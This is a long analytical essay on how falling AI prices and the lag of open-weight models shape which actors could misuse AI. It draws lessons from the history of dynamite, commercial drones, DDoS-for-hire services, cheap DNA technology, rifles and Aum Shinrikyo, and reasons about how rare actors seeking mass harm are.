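Most early research on AI and biological risk looked at one part of the chain, access to information and help with planning. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed that work in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and called for whole-chain analysis, covering both what a model knows about biology and how AI affects the skills, materials, facilities and other things a project needs. They knew of no empirical study linking access to information through a language model to the later steps.

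They conclude that an attack may remain unlikely even if AI makes information much easier to get. In the chain model, this depends on how hard the information step was to begin with and whether the same system also helps with later steps. Both questions remain open because the relevant studies are missing. GovAI's later bioterrorism forecast tries to cover more of the chain by breaking an attack into stages.

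Even people who know the work find it difficult to put numbers on every stage. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* describes how two experts estimated the number of Americans with the resources to misuse one area of biology. Each started with a large population and narrowed it one requirement at a time. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought including the private sector could raise the figure to as much as three times that. Montague started with several times as many people and ended with 40 to 70.

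Their results differ by a factor of at least roughly a hundred, mainly because they disagreed about how hard one step is and how likely someone would be to notice. Smaller disagreements could have had the same effect. If two people's estimates differ by a factor of just over two on each of six steps, always in the same direction, their overall estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

Adding more steps to a model does not fix this. The National Academies criticised the 2006 assessment for using unnecessarily complicated probability models, far more detailed than the existing data supported, and questioned how it represented terrorists' behaviour. A rough ranking of the steps by difficulty can be made with weaker data than a forecast of attacks needs. If one step is a thousand times harder than the next hardest, estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten will still identify it, and researchers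 can then test whether AI helps people pass it.

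## How fast AI gets cheaper, and who gets it when

Whether AI can help someone past a hard step depends partly on which AI systems they can get. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, but within months other developers match those systems, and the price of using an equally good one drops. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to explain why abilities spread like this while the richest developers stay ahead.

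### Cheaper training helps rich and poor alike

Developers train an AI system by running a vast number of calculations on data, and they call the computing power this takes compute. In the model, money buys compute, and more compute improves performance, such as how accurately a program labels pictures. Over time, a dollar buys more compute, and a given level of performance takes less of it. The number of calculations AI chips deliver per dollar roughly doubles every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods also halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. Actual costs fell at a similar pace. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of images cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

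As training gets cheaper, more actors can afford to train a model of a given quality, and an actor with a fixed budget can train a better one. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs fall tenfold every two years and that a new capability first costs $100 million. A large developer with that budget can afford it immediately, a company with $1 million can afford it after four years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can afford it after eight. By then, the developer's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The developer is still eight years ahead of the hobbyist because its budget is still 10,000 times larger.

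The wait depends on how far apart the budgets are and how fast costs fall. At 3.6-fold a year, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget waits a little over five years, or longer if the leader's spending is growing. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has been increasing its compute spending about fourfold a year. The spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers rather than for training. But if a leader's training budget grew that fast, an actor with a fixed budget would need about two years to match each year of the leader's progress. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4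 in 2023.

The lead matters less when a task can only be done so well. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a post office would gain little from a better one. Some steps in a harmful project may need only a moderately good model, and once a poor actor has one, a rich actor's better model gives no advantage on those steps. But even a slight lead can decide a direct contest, such as when two trading firms race for the same deal or an attacker faces a target that has a newer model.

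Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to be the first to encounter most dangerous capabilities. The capabilities of some specialised models may be exceptions, because these models need much less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as the language model GPT-3.

An actor can benefit from a model without training it. Anyone can pay to use one over the internet or download an open-weight model, and a state or a major terrorist group might try to steal one. The price of using a model therefore matters more to nearly every threat actor than the price of training one.

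### The price of using a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Prices for individual tasks can fall much faster or slower than that average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents. The price had fallen 725-fold, whereas at 13-fold a year it would have fallen only about 47-fold. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold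 on another.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the slowdown is gradual, a job that costs $10,000 when AI can first do it would cost less than $50 two years later. A small group would then have to wait a year or two at most before it could afford to use AI for a newly possible task.

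An actor can also spend the savings on more attempts. At the January 2025 price, $1,000 bought about 3,300 answers to the science exam, and at the later price it bought 2.5 million. Extra attempts help most when the actor can tell which ones succeeded. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a beginner with a hundred conflicting answers to a chemistry question may be no better off than with one.

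Other measures of price show a much slower fall. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the Oxford economist Zhu compared about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, after adjusting for model quality, prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and companies charge by the amount of text.

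These results conflict less than they seem. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu measured prices across the market, where many buyers pay more than they have to. Last year's level of performance can be bought for very little, but buyers who always want the newest reasoning model may pay as much per task as before and get better work. The cheapest price is probably the better guide to what a threat actor with little money would pay, provided an older level of performance is good enough for the task.

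Still, neither estimate is precise. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the estimated yearly change shifted by two-thirds. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so this subsidy may explain part of the fall in prices. If it ended, prices could rise again for people who use the companies' servers.

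### How long the newest abilities stay under supervision

A customer with a credit card can use the best public models on the day they come out, as a large company can. The gap between a lone individual and a state is much smaller in access to these models than in money or staff. But the developer supervises that use. A new ability therefore stays under the developer's control for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

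*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the companies' staff and anyone who stole a private model would have had the ability for longer than the measured lag.

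Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. Open models also trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

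The three-month figure may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and it may then do worse on unfamiliar work. Someone planning harm would mostly give a model unfamiliar work, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

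A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability, because the best models improve quickly. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and the difference in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Running an AI model costs money even when its weights are free to download. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. A state or a well-funded organisation can buy the machines needed to run a model of this size, but a lone individual would probably have to rent them or pay a hosting company per request. The company providing the service would then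 have a record of the customer and a chance to notice what they are doing.

### Small models and the "meek models" argument

People who want to run a model on their own computer need a smaller one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any size. Its comparison used exam-style tests and people's ratings of chatbot answers. A small model that matches last year's leader on an exam may not match it on long tasks done as an agent, which are harder. But if the finding holds more widely, an individual with a good gaming computer gets an ability, privately and without supervision, about a year after large companies begin to sell it.

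*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, those built on modest budgets, will eventually come close to the best models in ability, even if the richest developers keep increasing their budgets much faster than everyone else. The argument relies on diminishing returns. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces its errors by less than the previous one did.

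Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of a model's avoidable errors. If a small developer's model makes 100 avoidable errors on a test, a rival's model with a thousand times the compute makes 34, a gap of 66. If progress then gives both developers the equivalent of a thousand times more compute, the small developer's model makes 34 errors and the rival's makes 12, a gap of 22. Even with unlimited compute, the rival could then be at most 34 errors ahead, because no model can make fewer than zero errors.

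If this is right, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and rich actors gradually lose the advantage that better AI gives them. They would keep other advantages, such as laboratories, staff and the ability to run many copies of a model at once.

A small difference in error rates can matter a great deal in a long task, which weakens the argument. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a hundred steps without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time does so in 90 per cent. The argument also assumes that developers keep training towards the same goal of predicting text, but a leading developer that finds a better way to train can open a new lead.

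The evidence so far is inconclusive. The lag in cybersecurity has narrowed, but Raschka's figures show no steady decline overall. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. These models are also poor tests of the argument, because companies such as Amazon have ample resources. Small models that run on a home computer are a closer test. If their lag stayed at a year, they would be keeping pace with the leading models but not catching up.

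### Why the goal does not get 13 times cheaper

These prices are for AI, which is only one part of a project's cost. A restaurateur who uses a language model to write the business plan and do the accounts still has to pay for rent, ovens and a cook.

Suppose a project costs 100 units, 40 of which are spent on AI. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, those 40 units become about 3, and the total drops to about 63. Another 13-fold fall would save fewer than 3 more units, and even if AI were free, the rest of the project would still cost 60.

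How fast prices fall therefore affects only how soon the total approaches 60. If they fall 13-fold a year, the total comes within one unit of 60 in about a year and a half. If they halve each year, as Zhu found, it takes about five years.

The cost floor drops when AI takes over more of the work, and the table shows how much this matters. Its last column assumes that money is the only barrier and that resources follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, close to several of the estimates for personal wealth.

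| Share of the cost that AI can replace | Total after a 13-fold fall in AI's price | Total if AI were free | Largest possible growth in capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63 | 60 | 2.2-fold |
| 80% | 26 | 20 | 11-fold |
| 95% | 12 | 5 | 89-fold |

If the share AI can replace is 40 per cent, the number of capable actors can at most slightly more than double, however far the price of AI falls. Doubling the share to 80 per cent allows an 11-fold increase. A new ability that lets AI do work people used to do can therefore add more capable actors than years of falling prices for its existing abilities. The growth could be smaller than the table allows if the part AI cannot replace includes the hardest step, since money saved elsewhere may not help with that step.

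Agents are the most likely way for the share to rise, because they can carry out whole tasks, but they cannot yet reliably replace an ordinary employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

The share of the cost that an AI agent could eventually take over depends on the goal. It might be most of the cost for an email fraud, which is nearly all computer work, but much less for a project that needs a laboratory.

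## What happened when earlier dangerous technologies became cheap

Capable AI agents are too new for anyone to know what people with harmful goals will do as the agents get cheaper. Other dangerous technologies became cheap years or decades ago, and researchers know roughly who misused them, how soon, and how much harm followed. The size of the price drop predicts the harm poorly. Reading DNA became more than 100,000 times cheaper without any known mass attack by an amateur, while assault rifles spread through dozens of wars with no comparable drop in price.

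### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mining and construction. Within ten years, he had a stake in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries (Lundström, *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies*). Competition between British and German manufacturers pushed prices down until the companies made a price agreement in 1884 and formed a trust in 1886. It is hard to say how far the price fell, but dynamite sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound, a fraction of a labourer's daily wage (Cronin 2020, *Technology and Strategic Surprise*).

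Political groups took more than a decade to make much use of dynamite. The Russian revolutionaries of the People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, fourteen years after the patent. Irish nationalists began bombing British cities in the same decade, and Jensen's *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* records that they injured 70 people on the London Underground in 1883. Organisations ran both campaigns. Anarchists, who mostly acted alone or in small circles, carried out their best-known bombings in the 1890s. Whelehan's *The Dynamiters* quotes the Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero, who thought that "minute bodies or groups" with dynamite had made mass insurrection obsolete.

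The harm was smaller than the fear it caused. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or fewer than five deaths a year. That total includes attacks with guns and daggers. Overland describes a single bombing at Barcelona's opera house that killed twenty people. Anarchists or former anarchists also assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, but the best-known of these killings did not involve dynamite. The assassins shot King Umberto of Italy and President McKinley, and stabbed President Carnot of France.

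Jensen reports that anarchist terrorism did not exist in Russia before the revolution of 1905. In 1906 and 1907, political killers murdered about 4,000 people there. The historian Anna Geifman attributes at least half of those deaths to anarchists, or about 1,000 a year, some 200 times the yearly toll in the rest of the world. Russian revolutionaries had had dynamite for a quarter of a century by then, so a fall in its price cannot explain the change. But the state had temporarily lost control, and many more people had become willing to kill.

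Some evidence suggests that local supply mattered. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book *Power to the People*, reports that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data occurred within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives the distance as 200 miles for most attacks in Europe. But a circle with a 150-mile radius is larger than England and Wales combined. Manufacturers also had good reason to build near mines and industrial towns, where strikes and radical politics were common, so attacks might have clustered there anyway.

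Historians disagree about what ended the bombings. Hammes credits regulation with ending them in Europe and blames the lack of it for continued attacks in the United States, where anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. The dates in Europe don't fit this explanation well. Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium passed laws against the criminal use of explosives between 1883 and 1886, yet Jensen describes the 1890s as far more violent than the 1880s. Spain passed laws against anarchists in 1894 and 1896, but bombings there continued into the next century.

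Jensen gives most of the credit to politics. By 1900, Britain had more than twice as many union members as Germany and four times as many as France, so its discontented workers had another way to press their demands. In Italy, Prime Minister Giolitti tolerated strikes and tried to deny anarchists publicity. Police intelligence also helped. In 1906, Italian officers found three bombs beside a railway line the king was due to travel on. But informers sometimes made things worse. One used money from the Italian police to buy a revolver, then fired it at the king of Belgium. If Jensen is right, the intent rate fell in Italy and France while dynamite stayed cheap.

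### Small commercial drones

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small camera drone, for $679. The skill required to fly a small aircraft fell at least as much as the price. Hobbyists had flown model aircraft for decades, but most took practice to control. A beginner could fly a Phantom within minutes.

In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a lone plotter who had studied physics at Northeastern University, for planning to attack the Pentagon with an older technology, remote-controlled aircraft. The aircraft were affordable, but finding helpers exposed the plot because his supposed accomplices were undercover agents.

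Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that then ruled parts of Iraq and Syria, was the first violent group to use commercial drones on a large scale. One of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in October 2016, less than four years after the Phantom went on sale. In 2017, according to Hammes, the group flew 70 missions in 24 hours and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. The Iraqis could only fire back with small arms, which had little effect.

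Islamic State was far from a typical terrorist group. At its height it taxed millions of people and ran its own weapons workshops. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traces its purchases of drone parts through companies in several countries. The drone campaign faded as the group lost its territory and its enemies brought in jamming equipment. The drone manufacturer DJI also programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, the political scientist Jennifer Spindel contrasts DJI with Nobel, who collected no information about the people who used dynamite. DJI's drones sent the company their location at every launch. In this respect, the developer of an open-weight AI model is closer to Nobel than to DJI.

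States then took up small drones on a scale no terrorist group could match. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies began flying cheap attack drones, many costing around $500. Ukraine built more than a million of them in 2024. At $500 each, a million drones cost $500 million, a modest sum for a country at war but far more than nearly any terrorist group could afford.

Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, even though 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. Only an actor with many drones can sustain that failure rate. United Nations monitors counted nearly 400 civilians killed by short-range drones by April 2025.

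An organised group was therefore the first to exploit the fall in cost, but states gained the most military power from it. Cheap drones had both of the effects that Pilz and colleagues describe, giving weak actors a capability they had lacked and strong actors far more of it. The war has also trained thousands of pilots and created a large industry, so non-state groups may yet make more use of drones, much as dynamite's worst years in Russia came about four decades after it was patented.

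### Online attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or game server with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot reach it. Services known as booters sell these attacks to customers who need no technical skill, typically for a few tens of dollars a month or less. Police closed Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018. Europol said that it charged as little as €15 a month, had more than 136,000 registered users and had launched four million attacks, or about 29 per registered user.

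These services were sold for misuse, so misuse began as soon as they were available. Many customers were teenagers who wanted to knock an opponent out of an online game. Most attacks caused a short interruption, although some hit schools, businesses and public services. Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to the fear that a fall in cost will turn large numbers of lone individuals into attackers. It also supports the suggestion by one of Schneier's readers that specialists could package the hard parts for everyone else, since a few skilled operators sold their abilities to thousands of people who lacked them.

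That arrangement also gave the police a target, since closing one service cuts off all its customers at once. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing individual services reduced attacks only briefly. A wider operation in December 2018, in which the FBI seized 15 sites and made arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. A cut of that size over ten weeks prevents about 6 per cent of a normal year's attacks.

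Advertising may have limited attacks as effectively as arrests did. For about six months from late December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while the number on American targets kept rising. One comparison between two countries cannot prove that the advertisements caused this, but the result makes sense if many customers were curious teenagers who didn't think of themselves as criminals.

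Later takedowns had a smaller effect. Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied an international operation that began in December 2022. Over half of the seized services returned under new addresses, typically within a day. These lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in 2023 made little difference to the number of attacks. The market recovered partly because starting another service was cheap. Police can hold such a market down, but only if they keep returning to it.

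### DNA gets cheap and the garage attacks do not come

*The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies* (Carlson, 2003) plotted how quickly laboratories were getting better at sequencing DNA, which means reading its chemical letters, and at synthesizing it, which means making a strand with a chosen order of letters. Charts of this kind became known as Carlson curves, and they look much like the charts of falling AI prices.

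According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price fell fastest in the four years from late 2007, from roughly $7 million to under $8,000. That is about 5.5-fold a year, compared with the 13-fold a year that Roodman and Bye found for AI. The price of DNA synthesis, which is the relevant one for judging how quickly people could make new biological material, fell much more slowly, by about a hundredfold between 2000 and the late 2010s.

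Many experts expected amateurs to benefit from synthetic biology, the attempt to turn biology into a form of engineering. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) collected their forecasts. Carlson had called the proliferation of skills inevitable. Drew Endy, a founder of the field, wrote that society would probably be unable to control the spread of the technology. In 2009 two political scientists, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and a European ethics panel warned of "garage terrorism".

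By 2014 DIYbio.org, an organisation for people who do biology outside professional laboratories, had more than 2,000 members. Far fewer regularly did experiments, and most of those who did worked in shared community laboratories, where other people could see what they were doing. No known mass attack has come from amateur biology. The best-known biological attack of the period, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who already had the access and training that cheap DNA was supposed to make unnecessary.

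Jefferson and colleagues argue that the forecasts didn't account for tacit knowledge. Their evidence includes studies of iGEM, a competition in which student teams try to build working biological systems from standard parts. The teams struggled even though they had university laboratories and guidance from professors. One student who planned to divide the summer between computer modelling and laboratory work gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics. Another study described repeated failed experiments and standard parts that didn't work reliably. Jefferson and colleagues also held a workshop where synthetic biologists compared the field to aircraft manufacture, in which standard parts make it possible to build aeroplanes systematically but don't enable a member of the public to build one and run an airline.

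This is good evidence that cheap materials and online information did not make biology easy for beginners before 2014. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the students the researchers observed had neither today's tools nor an AI system to ask when an experiment failed. The absence of attacks is also ambiguous. Amateurs may have lacked the skill, but most of them surely had no wish to hurt anyone. A lack of tacit knowledge hindered even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists and intended to kill people.

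### Rifles, printed guns and nuclear weapons

The AK-47, or Kalashnikov, shows that a weapon can spread widely without a steep fall in price. The Soviet Union adopted it in the late 1940s and kept it secret. After 1956 it supplied the rifle to allies and let them build their own, and factories in China, Egypt and eastern Europe soon mass-produced it. *Weaponomics* (Killicoat, 2007) compiles Kalashnikov prices from around the world for 1986 to 2005. The rifle typically cost a few hundred dollars, and about $200 less in Africa than elsewhere. Countries where rifles were cheaper had a higher risk of civil war, even after Killicoat controlled for other known causes.

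Two of Cronin's figures about the rifle need caution. The first is that rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin thinks the Kalashnikov was one cause of the rise, but the second period starts several years before the rifle left Soviet hands and includes the end of the European empires. In Law and colleagues' roundtable, Cronin also says that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. That looks too high, since the Global Burden of Disease project estimated that all firearms together caused about 250,000 deaths outside war in 2016, including suicides.

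3D-printed guns have so far caused much less harm than many people feared. In May 2013, an American group published the files for a mostly plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. But a new weapon adds little where better ones are already cheap and easy to buy, as ordinary guns are in the United States. Rebels in Myanmar, who had few other sources of weapons, did use printed guns after the 2021 military coup, but they generally preferred factory-made ones when they could get them.

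Knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons spread, while building them stayed expensive. In the 1960s the American government asked a few newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. But they had no plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments guard those materials and restrict trade in the equipment that produces them.

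Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that these restrictions explain why so few states have the bomb. Gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, rely on decades-old engineering, and Kemp argues that many developing countries could build simple ones without foreign help or controlled imports. If so, more states could build a bomb than have done so, and many of them have chosen not to. The argument applies to states, which can support an industrial project for years, and does not imply that a small group could build a bomb.

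### Which technologies violent groups adopt

Cronin proposes a theory of "lethal empowerment" to explain why some of these technologies spread among violent groups. Cronin first distinguishes between open and closed technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, governments and scientific elites restrict access, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open one, the public can buy the technology, experiment with it and find new uses for it. Cronin considers both the late nineteenth century and the present to be open periods.

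According to Cronin, violent groups rarely use the most advanced technology and instead adapt what is already widespread. Hammes reports that Cronin thinks they look for technology that is accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, and effective. It also helps if the technology is useful in many settings, works well with other new technologies, has symbolic power and can be used in unexpected ways.

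The cases fit some of these traits better than others.

| Technology | Price | Usable with little training | Violent use outside states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Fell, by an uncertain amount | Mostly | Widespread from the 1880s |
| Kalashnikov | No steep fall | Yes | Widespread after exports began |
| Small drones | Fell | Yes | Mainly organised armed groups |
| Attacks for hire | Low from the start | Yes | Immediate and very common, usually minor |
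| DNA sequencing and synthesis | Fell steeply | No | No known mass attack by amateurs |
| Printed guns | Files are free | Partly | Limited |
| Nuclear weapons | Stayed very high | No | None |

Ease of use separates the widely misused technologies from the rest much better than price does, and better than openness does. The Kalashnikov was developed in a closed programme and spread because a state chose to distribute it, as Cronin acknowledges. Cronin also counts CRISPR, a widely available gene-editing tool, among today's open technologies, but like cheap DNA, and unlike dynamite, it has not been widely misused. The chain model would predict this if using a technology, rather than paying for it, is usually the hardest step.

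This reading benefits from hindsight. In 2009, informed people thought that biology was about to become easy to use, and they would have put a "yes" where the table has a "no". The theory can predict danger only if someone can judge ease of use in advance, ideally by watching beginners try the technology.

Deborah Avant, another reviewer in the roundtable, objects that nearly all of Cronin's criteria also describe useful inventions. A bicycle is cheap, simple, easy to carry and good for many purposes. The criteria may therefore fit most widely misused technologies and still do little to help identify the next one. Cronin is more modest about how often terrorists innovate, writing in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that most attacks still rely on familiar tools, though open innovation is gradually affecting what terrorists choose to do.

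### The technologies nobody misused

The cases also have a selection problem, because histories of dangerous technologies include those that terrorists used, such as dynamite, and leave out those that posed no threat to public order, such as the sewing machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 technologies became cheap, 60 of them had Cronin's traits, and violent groups widely misused five of those 60 and none of the other 40. A historian who studied only the five would find the traits every time, yet a new technology with the same traits would have only a one in twelve chance of being widely misused.

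Cronin replies that *Power to the People* examines why two lethal technologies had such an outsized effect, and was never meant to be a random sample of them. It also covers several rival explosives and firearms that didn't spread. Those comparisons help explain why bombers preferred dynamite to similar products, but they can't show how often a cheap and useful invention leads to violence, because they include only weapons and explosives.

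Ordinary vehicles were cheap and easy to use for most of a century before terrorists began regularly driving them into crowds. Engelsberg Ideas' *Keeping it simple* reports that the 2016 lorry attack in Nice killed 86 people, more than half the number of deaths Jensen attributes to anarchists outside Russia over 35 years. No recent fall in the price of lorries explains the timing. Propaganda and imitation are more likely causes, and both affect intent rather than capability. Anyone studying vehicles in 1990 would probably have classed them as a technology that terrorists had mostly left alone.

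Selection bias can also make the past look safer than it was. No list of earlier technologies can include one that destroyed the civilisation that invented it, because nobody would be left to compile the list. The worst attack in these cases was also small compared with the disasters in Bostrom's thought experiments, so the cases are much better evidence of how many people take up a cheap weapon than of what happens if one of those weapons can kill millions.

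## Why few capable actors attempt mass harm

Very few of the people who misused dynamite, drones or booters were trying to kill as many people as they could. The argument that cheaper tools lead to catastrophe depends on how many people with that aim are also capable of achieving it.

### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the minority of actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The figure isn't based on data. The variety of human motives is a good reason to think the group exists, but we can't tell from it whether the group has 80 members or 8,000.

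Most of those people could not build anything dangerous. Sotos counted 180,000 authors as trained in genetic techniques. If they were typical of humanity, and one person in a million belonged to the residual, there would be about a one in six chance that the group included at least one such person.

History provides a rough check on how often capable people attempt mass harm. Suppose that 180,000 people have been capable of ending civilisation for the past 25 years, and that none has tried. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, the chance of seeing no attempts would be only about 1 per cent. At one in ten million, it would be 64 per cent. The absence of attempts is therefore good evidence against the higher rate but almost no evidence against the lower one. Yet even the lower rate gave civilisation a median lifespan of 39 years in Sotos's formula, if every attempt succeeds.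 Some attempts may also have failed unnoticed.

In that formula, halving each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe doubles the median. Bostrom is much less hopeful about changing people's motives. If a weapon were easy enough for anyone to use, halving the number of people willing to use it might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 10,000 people are willing. Cutting that group to 5,000 helps only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000, and the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent. The results differ because Bostrom's attackers all act once they can, while Sotos's actors each have a tiny chance of acting in any year. Bostrom thinks screening could help while a technology is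 still so difficult that only the staff of certain laboratories can use it.

### What attackers have chosen so far

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anybody. States did far more damage. Historians recorded 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used biological weapons, and one Japanese attack in China led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

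Such incidents are rare, which fits Cronin's observation that most terrorists rely on familiar tools. One of the five "myths" Jefferson and colleagues list is that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. By "myths" they mean misleading assumptions rather than plain falsehoods. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, recommended biological weapons in his manifesto. Bleek points out in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained any. He used a bomb and guns, and the guns killed most of his victims.

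The same person or group must also have both malice and skill. Suppose that one person in a million wants mass destruction, one in 10,000 has the skill to cause it, and the two traits are unrelated. Fewer than one person in the world would have both. The true number could be lower, since someone full of hatred may struggle to finish long training. It could also be higher if people who want to kill seek out the skill. But if AI raised the skilled share to one in 100, about 80 people would have both traits, even if no one became more malicious.

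### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo combined malice and skill to an unusual degree. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study of the sect, draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Aum began in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo and had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. By 1995, according to Bleek, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. Its scientific leaders included a physicist, a doctor, a chemist and a man who had done doctoral research on viruses.

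In February 1990 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election, in which its leader, Shoko Asahara, won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. It then spent five years and millions of dollars more on weapons. As far as anyone knows, its biological programme harmed no one outside the sect. Its chemists made the nerve agent sarin, and two attacks with it made thousands ill and killed 20 people, about a quarter as many as a lorry driver killed in Nice in 2016.

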